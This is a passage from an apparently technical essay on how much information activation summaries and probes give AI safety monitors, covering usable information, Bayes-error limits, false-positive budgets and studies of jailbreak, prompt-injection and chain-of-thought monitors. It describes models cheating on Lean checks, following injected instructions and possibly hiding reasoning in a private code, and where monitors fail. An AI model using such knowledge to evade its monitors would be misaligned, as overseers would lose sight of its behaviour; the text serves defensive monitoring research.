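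On noisy images of digits that shared only the digit, 16,384 pairs gave an estimate of 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, against a true value of about 3.32. But Abdelaleem and colleagues warn that if the critic is too simple to represent the relationship, the line can look straight while the estimate is wrong. This matters for monitoring because, although the relationship between activations and a yes/no label always passes through one number, r(X), that number can be a very complicated function of the activations.

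### At most one bit

A yes/no label has at most 1 bit of entropy, so I(Y; T) cannot exceed 1 bit, far below the levels at which guarantees run out. The contrastive estimator also turns into something familiar. Let π be the share of the batch with a given label, and define a forecast

Q(y | t) = π_y e^c(y, t) / [ π₀ e^c(0, t) + π₁ e^c(1, t) ]

The fraction inside the logarithm is then Q(yᵢ | tᵢ) / π_yᵢ, and the estimate equals the entropy of the batch's labels minus the cross-entropy of Q. A developer can therefore use an ordinary probe instead of a critic.

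The earlier split of cross-entropy into three parts gives the bound directly. H(Y | X) and the information lost add up to H(Y | T), and the forecasting penalty is never negative, so

I(Y; T) = H(Y) − H(Y | T) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy

If a binary label is balanced and a probe trained on the summary has a cross-entropy of 0.2 bits, the summary keeps at least 0.8 bits of information about the label. A probe that is always 97% confident and is right 97% of the time has about that cross-entropy.

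The cross-entropy must come from held-out cases, because a probe can overfit its training data. It also has a margin of error. If the probe never gives either label a probability below 1%, no penalty can exceed 6.64 bits. A standard result that McAllester and Stratos use then puts the true cross-entropy, with 95% probability, within

6.64 × √( ln 40 / 2N )

of the average over N independent held-out cases. That is ±0.09 bits for 10,000 cases and ±0.29 for 1,000. The usual normal approximation, which uses the observed spread of the penalties, gives about ±0.02 and ±0.05 for the 97% probe. It has no guarantee for small samples, but it is normally good enough for comparing summaries.

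For a rare property, the bound means little unless it is expressed as a share of H(Y). If one request in 1,000 is harmful, H(Y) is 0.0114 bits, and a cross-entropy of 0.005 bits shows only that the summary keeps at least 56% of H(Y). A cross-entropy of 0.2 bits would be far worse than the 0.0114 bits from always forecasting the base rate.

### What remains unknown

The summary loses at most 0.2 bits of information about the label, because the loss is one of the three parts that add up to 0.2 bits. The total does not show how large each part is. The activations themselves may leave 0.2 bits of uncertainty about the label, in which case the summary is sufficient. Or they may determine the label completely, and the summary may have discarded 0.2 bits. Telling these cases apart requires a lower bound on H(Y | X), but a probe's cross-entropy gives only an upper bound.

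No method can supply that lower bound from labelled samples alone without further assumptions. Suppose there are so many possible activation patterns that none occurs twice in the data. If a coin toss permanently set each pattern's label, H(Y | X) is 0. If every case gets a fresh toss, H(Y | X) is 1 bit. Either way, the data consist of distinct patterns with random-looking labels, so any estimate based on them is off by at least half a bit in one of the two situations. Real labels are not coin tosses, but in the cases that are hard for a probe, the label could be either fixed by the pattern or random given the pattern. McAllester and Stratos compare a lower bound on entropy to a proof that no superintelligence exists, since the bound would have to rule out every better predictor.

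Statisticians have studied the same problem as estimating the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve. H(Y | X) is at least twice the Bayes error. *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation* (Antos, Devroye and Györfi, 1999) proves that for any sequence of estimates, and any sequence of error levels shrinking to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution on which the estimates' average error is at least the given level at infinitely many sample sizes. This holds even when X is a single whole number. An estimate may eventually converge, but its user cannot know how close it is, however much data they have.

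Assumptions about smoothness do give a rate. *Learning to Benchmark* (2019) describes an estimator whose mean squared error shrinks as

N^(−2γ / (γ + d))

where γ measures how smooth the densities are and d is the number of dimensions. With γ = 1, halving this error takes about 45 times as many samples in 10 dimensions and more than 10⁶¹⁶ times as many in 4,096. Small samples cause trouble well before that. In tests with five-dimensional Gaussian data, *Meta learning of bounds on the Bayes classifier error* (2015) found that with 50 samples, estimated lower bounds often came out above the true Bayes error.

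A developer might instead estimate the floor by training larger and larger predictors on the activations until the cross-entropy stops falling, but a plateau alone doesn't prove that the floor has been reached. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), a survey, explains that without assumptions about the distribution, the error from using too limited a class of predictors can shrink arbitrarily slowly as the class grows. An even larger predictor might therefore lower the cross-entropy further.

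### What repeated labels can add

Having several people label each case partly solves this problem. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, work from η, the probability that a case is positive. The Bayes error is the average of the smaller of η and 1 − η, so it can be computed from each case's η without the inputs, whatever their dimension. Using the share of annotators who say yes in place of η biases the estimate downwards, but they show that the bias is at most 0.003 with about 50 labels per image on a standard image dataset.

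The same idea gives a lower bound for monitoring. Suppose Y is the verdict of one randomly chosen annotator who has read the complete text that the model processed. The activations are a function of that text, so they cannot leave less uncertainty about Y than the text does. Two independent annotators disagree about a case with probability 2η(1 − η), and the entropy of the verdict is always at least twice that. Therefore

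H(Y | X) ≥ 2 × disagreement rate

If two annotators disagree on 5% of conversations, at least 0.1 bits of uncertainty come from the labels themselves. A summary with a cross-entropy of 0.2 bits has then lost at most 0.1 bits of information.

This holds only if the extra annotators see everything the model saw and label the same way as whoever produced Y. In an example from Ushio and colleagues, the labels in the image dataset CIFAR-10 came largely from full-size pictures, but a later group of annotators saw only tiny versions. Their disagreement implied a Bayes error higher than the error rate of an existing model, which is impossible if both refer to the same labels. Developers would make the same mistake if they measured disagreement between single annotators but tested the probe against majority votes. The bound is also uninformative about properties such as a hidden aim, where disagreement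 may reflect what annotators cannot see.

A probe's own probabilities cannot replace repeated labels, even if they are perfectly calibrated. For example, a probe that gives every case in a balanced set a 50% chance of being positive is calibrated, but its probabilities would imply a Bayes error of 50% even if the activations fully determined every label.

### Comparing a summary with richer ones

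Since nobody can certify that a summary loses nothing, the practical test is to try to beat it:

1. Set aside test cases, keep near-copies of a conversation on the same side of the split, and weight the classes to match expected use.
2. Fit a flexible forecast from the summary, for example by sorting a one-number score into bins and using the share of positives in each. This makes the penalty for wrong probabilities small.
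3. Train richer predictors on the summary plus what it left out, such as other layers, separate tokens or nonlinear combinations. Choose the best one on validation data.
4. For each test case, subtract the richer predictor's penalty from the summary's. Report the average difference with a 95% interval.
5. Repeat the comparison with half and a quarter of the training data. If the richer predictor's advantage is still growing at full size, it needs more examples.
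6. Remove something known to be useful from the summary and check that the richer predictors detect the loss.

If the forecast from the summary is good, the average difference between the two scores is a lower estimate of the information lost, because the richer predictor's cross-entropy is at least H(Y | X). If the summary scores 0.20 bits and the best richer predictor scores 0.17, the summary has lost at least about 0.03 bits and at most 0.20, or at most 0.10 with the 5% disagreement above. Because both predictors are scored on the same cases, much of the random variation usually cancels, and the interval for the difference is narrower than for either score alone.

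Testing many candidates on the same held-out cases requires wider intervals. Each interval from the earlier formula only has to be about 1.5 times as wide for the guarantee to cover 100 cross-entropies at once.

When labels are scarce, a difference near zero is weaker evidence that the summary loses nothing, because a richer predictor may overfit and miss information that the activations contain. The comparison measures only usable information, meaning what the chosen predictors can extract. Suppose a developer uses 20,000 conversations to train a two-layer network that reads every layer, and finds an interval of −0.01 to 0.01 bits. The developer can say that they detected no loss with this network and that any gain it offered was probably below 0.01 bits, but a better predictor could still reveal a loss.

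## Whether the monitor can use the information

Mutual information does not depend on how hard the information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an encrypted message. Suppose Y is whether a message orders an attack, and the sender encrypts the message with RSA, a standard public-key method. Anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so the original and encrypted messages have the same mutual information with Y. But a classifier trained on the encrypted version would do no better than guessing.

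A more powerful classifier does not always help. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, discuss pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses. Let Y be whether a million-bit string came from such a generator, with a seed of 128 bits, or from real coin tosses. Someone who could try every seed would know the answer almost for certain, so the string holds nearly 1 bit of information about Y. A monitor with a realistic computing budget would extract practically none of it. (Cryptographers conjecture that such generators exist but have not proved it.)

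LLM activations are probably not that hard to read, since simple probes often work well on them. But a linear probe can fail on relationships far simpler than a cipher.

### One bit that a linear probe cannot extract

Suppose two activations, a and b, are independent and each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the property holds when their signs agree.

| a | b | Property holds | a + b | a × b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
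| +1 | +1 | yes | 2 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | yes | −2 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | no | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | no | 0 | −1 |

The pair determines the label, so it holds 1 bit of information about the label. A standard linear probe computes the score w₁a + w₂b + c and converts it to a probability with an S-shaped curve. The two positive cases score c + (w₁ + w₂) and c − (w₁ + w₂), which average to c, and the scores of the two negative cases also average to c. Because the penalty −log₂ Q is a convex function of the score, spreading the scores around c raises the average penalty. The probe therefore does best with both weights at zero and a forecast of 50% for every case. Its cross-entropy is then 1 bit, the same as without any activations, and its AUROC is 0.5 for any choice of weights.

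If the product a × b is added as a third input, a weight of 5 on it lowers the cross-entropy to about 0.01 bits, because the product is +1 in every positive case and −1 in every negative one. Larger weights bring the cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero. The product adds no mutual information, because it is computed from a and b.

How much information a monitor extracts depends on what it may do with the numbers. The sum a + b is a linear score, and an alarm at any sum above 1 catches half the positives with no false alarms. Forecasting 100% after an alarm and one third otherwise extracts 0.31 bits, while sorting the sum into three bins and fitting a forecast to each extracts the full 1 bit.

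### Defining usable information

Xu and colleagues build this dependence into the definition. Let V be the class of predictors the monitor may use, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains for this class is the lowest cross-entropy any of its members achieves:

H_V(Y | T) = lowest average of −log₂ f(Y | T), over all f in V

Usable information, which they call predictive V-information, is the reduction in that uncertainty from having the summary:

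I_V(T → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | T)

Here H_V(Y) is the lowest cross-entropy the class achieves without the summary. The class must include the option of ignoring its input, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every function, usable information equals mutual information. If the label is yes/no and the class allows any constant forecast, usable information never exceeds mutual information, and enlarging the class never lowers usable information.

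In the example, the pair (a, b) has 0 bits of usable information for standard linear probes, and the product has 1 bit. A developer who ranked the two summaries by I(Y; T) would rank them equally.

Processing can increase usable information, although by the data processing inequality it cannot increase mutual information. The inequality relies on the assumption that whoever holds X can carry out any calculation on it, including computing T(X) and forecasting from the result. If forecasts are limited to a class V, that combined calculation may fall outside V. For example, a linear probe cannot multiply two numbers and then apply a linear probe to the product.

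If processing the activations and then forecasting from the result is equivalent to a forecast already in V, the processing cannot add usable information. Averaging is linear, so for texts of a fixed length, a linear probe on the mean vector never has more usable information than a linear probe on all the tokens' vectors. Averaging can still improve the trained probe by reducing overfitting, but this benefit depends on the number of training examples.

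Restricting the class also makes the quantity possible to estimate. Xu and colleagues take the lowest cross-entropy the class achieves on N training cases, with and without the summary, and prove that with probability at least 1 − 2δ the difference is within

4R_N + 2K √( 2 ln(1/δ) / N )

nats of the true usable information. K is the largest size that the logarithm of a forecast can have. R_N, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the class can fit random noise on N cases, and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

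The bound is loose. If no forecast falls below 1%, K is about 4.6, and at 95% confidence the second term alone is 0.36 bits for 10,000 cases and 0.036 bits for a million. The held-out intervals described earlier are several times narrower. But a held-out test measures only the trained probe, while the bound also limits how much better any other probe in the class could be. Labelled samples alone cannot give such an upper limit for I(Y; X). For linear regression with weights of limited size, the bound depends only on the lengths of the vectors, not on the number of inputs.

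### What a summary adds to a baseline

A developer usually has a monitor already, such as a text classifier, and wants to know whether a summary of the activations would improve it. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) shows that comparing a probe trained on the summary with one trained on the baseline, B, can mislead, because the summary can score worse for lacking information the baseline already provides.

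Suppose half of all conversations are harmful. In 90% of conversations the wording determines the label, and in the other 10% only the activations do. B is +1 or −1, according to the label, where the wording determines it, and 0 elsewhere. The summary, T, is +1 or −1 in the remaining conversations and 0 elsewhere. Alone, B provides 0.9 bits of information about the label and T provides 0.1, so T is 0.8 bits behind in a direct comparison. But a linear probe that uses both can classify every conversation correctly.

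Conditional probing measures this by training one probe on the baseline and another on the baseline and the summary together:

I_V(T → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, T)

In the example this is 1 − 0.9 − 0 = 0.1 bits, which is what the summary would actually contribute.

Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to ELMo and RoBERTa, two older language models, using linear probes that predicted each word's part of speech. Their baseline was each model's first layer, which represents each word without its context. In the direct comparison on ELMo, the two later layers scored 0.20 and 0.16 bits above the baseline. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the apparent decline from one layer to the next came from information the first layer already had. In RoBERTa, too, information that depends on context lasted into much deeper layers than the direct comparison suggested. For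 named entities and sentiment, both methods showed the same pattern.

The earlier test for lost information is a conditional probe. It uses the summary as the baseline and trains richer predictors on the summary plus whatever it left out. Finding no gain rules out a gain only for the chosen class of predictors. For example, with a as the baseline and b as the summary, a linear conditional probe finds no gain even though a and b together determine the label.

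A small gain may also mean that there was little left to gain. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places each probe's score between a floor, the best prediction from some simple inputs, and a ceiling, the best prediction from the full input:

share recovered = (probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, a task that requires inferring how much the true effect varies between studies. Scores were R², the share of the target's variance that a predictor explains. When the test data changed so that sampling error in the studies mattered more, a probe's R² for the total weight of the evidence fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share recovered rose from 78% to 82%. The gain from conditional probing roughly halved, which by itself would have suggested that the model's representation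 had worsened.

Garg could calculate those ceilings exactly because the data were artificial. On real data, the ceiling has to be estimated, and the estimate tends to be too low, which makes the share recovered look too high. The floor is easier to estimate, and worth estimating. Garg computed one from the input text for each of four influential studies of what LLMs represent. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text alone largely explained others.

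### When the text already determines the activations

Activations X computed deterministically from the model's complete input O add no information for someone who already has O, so I(Y; X | O) = 0. Gao calls this the information ceiling and extends it to decisions. Since X = f(O), any alarm rule h(X) is also a rule on the text, h(f(O)). With unlimited computing, the best monitor of the text is therefore at least as good as the best monitor of the activations.

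The premise fails if the observer cannot read part of the text, such as a system prompt, a tool result or a passage of reasoning. It can also fail because of randomness, but only if the observer doesn't see the outcome. LLMs usually sample each output token from a probability distribution, so O still determines the later activations if it includes the sampled tokens, but not if it contains only the prompt.

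In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) created a case where the premise fails. They added a fixed random vector to the activations of Qwen3-14B, an open model, and chose the vector's sign at random each time. The text contained no information about the sign, but a trained monitor could identify it from the activations.

Even when the premise holds, activations can help a limited monitor. Suppose the text contains two signs, a and b, and one of the model's layers computes their product. The activations then add no mutual information, but they give a linear monitor one bit of usable information. A stronger text monitor might multiply the signs itself and gain nothing from the activations. Activations help in this case by saving the monitor computation, so their value depends on which text monitor the developer would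 otherwise use.

### Do the original activations matter?

Oldfield and colleagues then measured how much a monitor benefits from the activations of the original run, compared with activations the same model produces when it later processes a similar transcript. They used anecdotes from online forums in which people ask whether they were in the wrong. The model had to answer A or B, without written reasoning, after a user hinted at one of the answers. They also ran each question without the hint.

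The researchers kept only cases where the model gave the hinted answer. They labeled a case positive if the model had answered differently without the hint, so the monitor had to detect when the hint had changed the answer. In both positive and negative cases, someone who reads only the transcript sees a hint followed by a matching answer.

The monitor was an adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights added to the model. It became active only after the conversation ended, so it could not alter the activations it read. It then answered yes or no to the question "Would the answer have changed without the hint?" Because it could use every layer and token, the comparison doesn't depend on the choice of layer or pooling rule.

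Three controls changed the context but kept the original labels, with a separate monitor trained and tested on each:

- The paraphrased control reworded the anecdote and kept the model's answer.
- The serialised control kept all the text word for word but put the whole conversation into a single user message.
- The system-prompted control kept both the text and the chat format, and added an opening message explaining that the conversation was a replay.

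They also tested two simpler methods. One asked the model the same question without any training. The other used the answer margin, a single number from the original run that measures how strongly the model preferred the hinted answer. A weak preference suggests that the hint may have changed the answer. The table gives average AUROCs over five training runs.

| Method | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
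|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question without training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Answer margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Serialised | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| System-prompted | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original activations | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Advantage over the best control | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.009 |

The original activations scored best on every model, but they beat the best control by at most 0.014. On Gemma-4-12B, the 95% interval for the advantage included zero. The difference was somewhat more visible at a fixed threshold, where the F1 score on Qwen3-32B was 0.86 with the original activations and 0.82 with the best control.

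This advantage cannot come from information missing from the text, at least for the two controls that kept the exact words. Oldfield and colleagues recomputed the "original" activations by replaying the exact tokens through the model, and monitors trained on these did almost exactly as well as monitors trained on live activations. The two controls made the monitor work from an altered context, which lost a small amount of usable information. Missing information could contribute to the larger gap for paraphrases, 0.07 to 0.10, because rewording can remove details that affected the model's answer.

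The experiment also doesn't show that an ordinary text classifier would do as well, because all the controls gave the monitor activations from the same model, though not from the original run.

The original activations helped more on cases where rewording the anecdote changed the label, which made up 13% to 17% of the test sets. In these cases the model followed the hint under both wordings, but its answer without the hint depended on the wording. Every method did worse on them. The answer margin's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower than on the other cases, while monitors trained on the original activations had the highest average on all four models, often with a larger lead than before. A one-number summary that looks nearly as good as the original activations on average can therefore be much worse on the hardest cases. However, each of these subsets contains only about 130 to 170 cases, and Oldfield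 and colleagues do not claim to know why the original activations helped.

A second task tested two of the models as agents reviewing proposed code changes, with an injected note telling them to accept the changes. The original activations again beat the best control by about 0.01. The answer margin did much worse than the original activations on Qwen3-14B (AUROC 0.56 against 0.94) but slightly better on Gemma-4-12B (0.82 against 0.80), a difference small enough to be chance.

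The original activations also helped on Qwen3-14B when the monitor had to predict the effect of a hint the model had not yet received, so the benefit does not depend on observing the model respond to the hint. But all of these tests involve a choice between two answers, and the results may differ for long tasks with written reasoning.

### How much accuracy extra information can buy

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, work out how much a monitor can gain from a model's written reasoning, the text many LLMs produce before their final reply. Let O be what the monitor already has, in this case the prompt, and T the extra evidence, in this case the reasoning. For the best possible monitors,

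0 ≤ accuracy with O and T − accuracy with O ≤ √( 2 × I(Y; T | O) )

with the information in nats. The proof takes three steps:

1. For any given O and T, the gain in accuracy is at most the total absolute difference between the forecasts with and without T.
2. Pinsker's inequality limits that total difference to √(2 × KL), where KL is the divergence between the two forecasts.
3. Averaging over cases, and moving the average inside the square root, turns the divergence into I(Y; T | O).

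The limit can be halved because the probabilities in each forecast add up to 1, so no single probability can change by more than half the total difference. The result is the earlier bound on the damage from losing information, with each wrong guess counted as a loss of 1.

Anwar and colleagues also give the minimum amount of information needed to reach a target accuracy. If both labels are equally likely given only the prompt, the reasoning must provide at least 0.12 bits of information about the label for 70% accuracy, 0.53 bits for 90% and 0.92 bits for 99%.

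A monitor needs extra information to improve, but having it doesn't guarantee improvement. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a flag marks every harmful request along with enough harmless ones to cover 1% of traffic. The flag provides about 0.007 bits, more than half of the label's entropy. But a flagged request has only a 10% chance of being harmful, so always guessing "harmless" remains the most accurate policy, at 99.9%. Accuracy is the wrong measure of the information's value when harms are rare, because an operator who reviewed the flagged 1% would catch every harmful request.

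Information about the wrong thing doesn't help either. If R is the model's reply, and the property depends only on the prompt and the reply, then

I(R; T | O) = I(Y; T | O) + I(R; T | O, Y)

The monitor can gain only if the reasoning is informative about the reply, because otherwise both terms on the right are zero. But all of that information may lie in the second term. For example, reasoning that explains which algorithm a program will use may reveal nothing about whether the program also cheats on its tests.

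In one of their experiments, more information did not make the monitor better. They trained a model to translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, where it could cheat by writing statements that passed the syntax check but meant nothing. A monitor read the model's reasoning to detect this cheating. Rewarding information between the reasoning and the reply gave an estimated 0.059 nats and a monitor accuracy of 51%. Rewarding reasoning that led the monitor to the right verdict gave 0.018 nats and an accuracy of 81%. The accuracies are not strictly comparable, because the two models cheated at different rates.

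A practical monitor also falls short of the best possible one. Anwar and colleagues model it as first predicting the reply from the reasoning, then judging whether that reply has the property. If P marks the true probabilities and Q the monitor's, then

average KL( P(Y | O, T) ‖ Q(Y | O, T) ) ≤ average KL( P(R | O, T) ‖ Q(R | O, T) ) + average KL( P(Y | O, R) ‖ Q(Y | O, R) )

The first term on the right is the information gap, which is large when the monitor misunderstands the reasoning, for example because the model writes in a private code. The second is the elicitation error, which is large when the monitor would misjudge the reply even if it could see the reply. The monitor's loss of accuracy is at most the square root of twice the sum of these two terms. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger term in current LLMs, which are poor at hiding messages in their reasoning.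 If a model does use a private code, using the same model as the monitor removes the information gap.

Most of this carries over to activations. In an appendix, Anwar and colleagues let O be the prompt and the written reasoning, and show that adding the activations X can raise the best possible accuracy by at most √(2 × I(Y; X | O)). They treat activations as a separate channel that may hold information the text lacks. By the information ceiling, this term is zero for an ordinary LLM whose complete text is visible, so the best possible gain is also zero. Any improvement from activations must then come from reducing a practical monitor's errors. The theory also assumes the property is a feature of the model's output. Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether the theory applies to properties of the model itself, such as awareness of being tested. Detecting such properties is among the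 main reasons for monitoring activations.

They also compare practical monitors of the reasoning with practical monitors of the reply, and the same decomposition can be used to compare monitors of activations with monitors of text. Each monitor's cross-entropy is H(Y) minus its usable information, plus its shortfall relative to the best monitor in its class. Suppose an LLM that reads the text has 0.70 bits of usable information but falls 0.15 bits short because its training set is small, while a linear probe on the activations has 0.60 bits and falls 0.02 short. The probe then extracts 0.58 bits and the LLM 0.55, so the probe is the better monitor until the developer has enough examples to train the LLM properly.

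## From an informative summary to a usable alarm

Mutual information and usable information are averages over all cases. An alarm's performance depends on far fewer, mainly the harmful cases and the highest-scoring harmless ones. When harm is rare and the operator can tolerate few false alarms, two equally informative summaries can differ greatly in how many harmful cases they catch.

### Equal information, different alarms

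Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, so the harmful/harmless label has 0.0114 bits of entropy. A developer has to choose between two yes/no flags. Flag A marks half of the harmful requests and no harmless ones. Flag B marks 99% of the harmful requests and 2.43% of the harmless ones.

When A is up, no uncertainty remains. It is down for 99.95% of requests, and their chance of harm is about 0.05%, which has an entropy of 0.0062 bits. So

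I(Y; A) = 0.0114 − 0.9995 × 0.0062 ≈ 0.0052 bits

B is up for 2.53% of requests. Their chance of harm is 3.9%, which has an entropy of 0.2385 bits. When B is down, the chance of harm is about 1 in 97,000, with an entropy of 0.00018 bits. So

I(Y; B) = 0.0114 − (0.0253 × 0.2385 + 0.9747 × 0.00018) ≈ 0.0052 bits

Suppose the operator can tolerate false alarms on only 0.1% of harmless requests. Flag A catches 50% of the harmful ones. Flag B marks 24 times as many harmless requests as the limit allows, and nothing in the summary separates them from the harmful ones it marks. To stay within the limit, the operator can act on only a random 4% or so of Flag B's flags, which catches about 4% of the harmful requests.

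With a larger budget, B catches more harmful requests than A. The two flags catch equally many at a budget of about 1.2%, and at 2.43% B catches 99% while A catches 51%. AUROC doesn't show which flag is better at a given budget either, because it is 0.75 for A and 0.98 for B whatever the budget.

### Why near-sufficiency is not enough

A sufficient summary loses nothing at any allowed false positive rate, just as it loses nothing under any choice of costs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the rule that catches the largest share of harmful cases at a given false positive rate flags a case when its likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold (choosing at random, if necessary, for cases exactly at the threshold), and a sufficient summary determines that ratio. The best true positive rate at each false positive rate forms a curve, and *Bounding Neyman-Pearson Region with f-Divergences* (2025) shows that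 studying this curve is equivalent to studying the lowest achievable error rate at every base rate. Mutual information reduces the curve to one number, so very different curves can share the same value.

A summary that loses only a little information can still make a monitor miss most harmful cases. Suppose a test set is balanced, so the label has 1 bit of entropy, and the activations determine the label exactly. A summary that merges all the harmful cases with 1% of the harmless ones keeps 96% of the information about the label. But at a false-positive budget of 0.1%, a monitor using that summary catches only 10% of the harmful cases, while a monitor using the activations could catch all of them.

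Mutual information doesn't determine the overall error rate either. *Using Monte Carlo Tree Search to Calculate Mutual Information in High Dimensions* (2023) gives the two classical limits on the lowest achievable error rate for a yes/no label. With balanced classes and 0.5 bits of information, these limits are 11% and 25%. A flag that is wrong in 11% of cases of each kind reaches the lower limit, while a summary that reveals the label in half of all cases and nothing in the rest reaches the upper one. With the false-alarm rate capped at 1%, however, the summary catches 51% of harmful cases and the flag catches 8%, even though the summary has the higher overall error rate.

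Researchers who measure how much a program leaks about a secret had a similar problem with averages. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains that mutual information is an average suited to many uses of a channel, whereas an attacker may see only one output. A program that reveals a whole 80-bit key one time in ten leaks 8 bits on average, the same as a program that always reveals 8 bits of the key, but an attacker has a 10% chance of learning the key from the first program and almost no chance from the second. The field therefore adopted measures based on the chance of guessing the secret.

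Mutual information is still a better guide than overall accuracy when harm is rare. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) gives an example in which a classifier that minimises errors stops identifying the rare class, while one that maximises mutual information identifies a significant share of it. The paper does not prove that this always happens.

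### Comparing summaries at a fixed false positive rate

The direct remedy is to set the false positive rate at a level the operator can tolerate and choose the summary that misses the fewest harmful cases at that rate. Li, Chen and Tong (2019) develop this rule in *A flexible model-free prediction-based framework for feature ranking* and give an example with two Gaussian scores. In harmless cases, both scores have mean −5 and standard deviation 2. In harmful cases, the first has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the second has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 3.5.

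| Measure | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest overall error, balanced classes | 10.6% | 11.3% |
| Harmful cases missed at 1% false positives | 43.1% | 29.9% |
| Harmful cases missed at 20% false positives | 4.9% | 8.4% |

The second score is more spread out in harmful cases. More harmful cases therefore score far above the harmless ones, which helps at a strict threshold, but more also score among the harmless ones, which hurts at a loose threshold. Li and colleagues prove that two Gaussian scores rank in the same order at every false positive rate only if both have the same ratio of harmless to harmful standard deviation. They call such a consistent ranking an exception.

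Their rule also has an advantage over ranking by bits, because the miss rate at a fixed false positive rate does not depend on what share of the test set is harmful. A developer can therefore compare summaries on a balanced set without reweighting the cases.

The ranking of real detectors can also depend on the false-alarm rate. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four jailbreak detectors that use a model's internal signals. One of them, MTK, compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of harmless and malicious reference prompts. On Llama-3-8B, MTK had a mean AUROC of 0.962 over twelve families of attack, against 0.938 for a linear probe. With thresholds set for 5% false alarms, MTK also caught more attacks on average, 74% against 68%. But with thresholds set for 1%, MTK caught 17% and the probe caught 42%, the highest figure at that setting for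 any internal detector on any of the four models.

A family of attacks can also score just below the threshold. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for attacks built from one template with an added suffix. It caught 11% of them at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, because most of their scores fell in the narrow range between the two thresholds.

Outside activation monitoring, too, detectors with similar overall performance can differ widely at low false positive rates. *SPARC* (2026), a study of recognising speakers from transcripts of their speech, compared two LLMs with AUROCs of 0.790 and 0.789. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, one had a true positive rate of 12.1% and the other 1.1%. Part of that gap may come from coarse scores, because it is hard to set a strict threshold when an LLM keeps giving the same few round numbers. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*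 (2026) likewise reports that the detectors with the best overall ranking were not always the best at conservative settings.

### What a false alarm costs

The right false positive budget depends on what follows an alarm. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found low true positive rates at a 1% false positive rate on all but one of its test sets. But its probes were meant as a first filter before a more compute-intensive check, and the paper argues that false positive rates of 20% to 40% could be reasonable for that purpose. An operator with such a budget would choose flag B in the example above, while one who blocks requests directly would probably choose flag A.

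Even a first filter can create many hours of further checking. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied probes that read an agent's activations after each tool output to detect instructions planted by an attacker. They assumed that 1% of tool outputs contain an attack and that a second check takes one second. With the alarm set to trigger above 50% probability, the standard probe sent a median of 315,000 out of every million outputs to the second check, which would take about 88 hours. Better training data reduced this to 74,000 outputs and 21 hours.

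A default threshold of 50% doesn't take the operator's budget into account. Kale and Vishwanath also set thresholds that flagged 1% of normal tool outputs in the applications used for training. At those thresholds, on new tasks in the same applications, the improved probe flagged a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79% for the standard probe.

For some properties, an alarm can't catch most cases without many false positives. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), probes for mistakes in an LLM's tool use had a false positive rate of about 34% when set to catch 90% of the mistakes in models with 70 billion parameters. In models with about 8 billion parameters, the rate was 50% to 60%.

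### Setting a threshold that stays within its budget

To aim for a false positive rate of 5%, one can take a sample of harmless cases and choose the threshold that 5% of them exceed, but the true rate will often be higher, because a sample quantile is about as likely to be too low as too high. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) reports 1,000 simulations of this method, each with about 500 harmless cases. The true rate was above 5% in about half of them.

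To be more certain, the developer has to choose a stricter threshold. The strictest that a sample can supply is its highest harmless score. Consider the score that exactly 5% of all harmless cases exceed. The highest of m independent calibration scores lies below that level only if all m of them do, which has probability 0.95^m. For 59 cases this is 4.8%, and for 58 it is 5.1%. A developer therefore needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to certify any threshold at 5% with 95% confidence. Gao, who uses the same method, writes the general condition as

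m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

where α is the budget and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. With δ at 5%, a budget of 1% requires 299 harmless cases and a budget of 0.1% requires 2,995.

Using only the minimum of 59 harmless cases also results in fewer detections than the budget would allow. If the threshold is the highest of the 59 scores, the actual false positive rate averages only 1/60, or 1.7%. With 1,000 harmless cases, the developer can set the threshold at the 39th highest score and still have 95% confidence of staying within the budget, and the actual rate then averages 3.9%.

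The certificate applies only to harmless cases and doesn't indicate how many harmful ones the monitor will catch. It also relies on the calibration cases being independent and coming from the same distribution as the cases in use.

Independence often fails for agents, because one task can involve many checks. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten checks is

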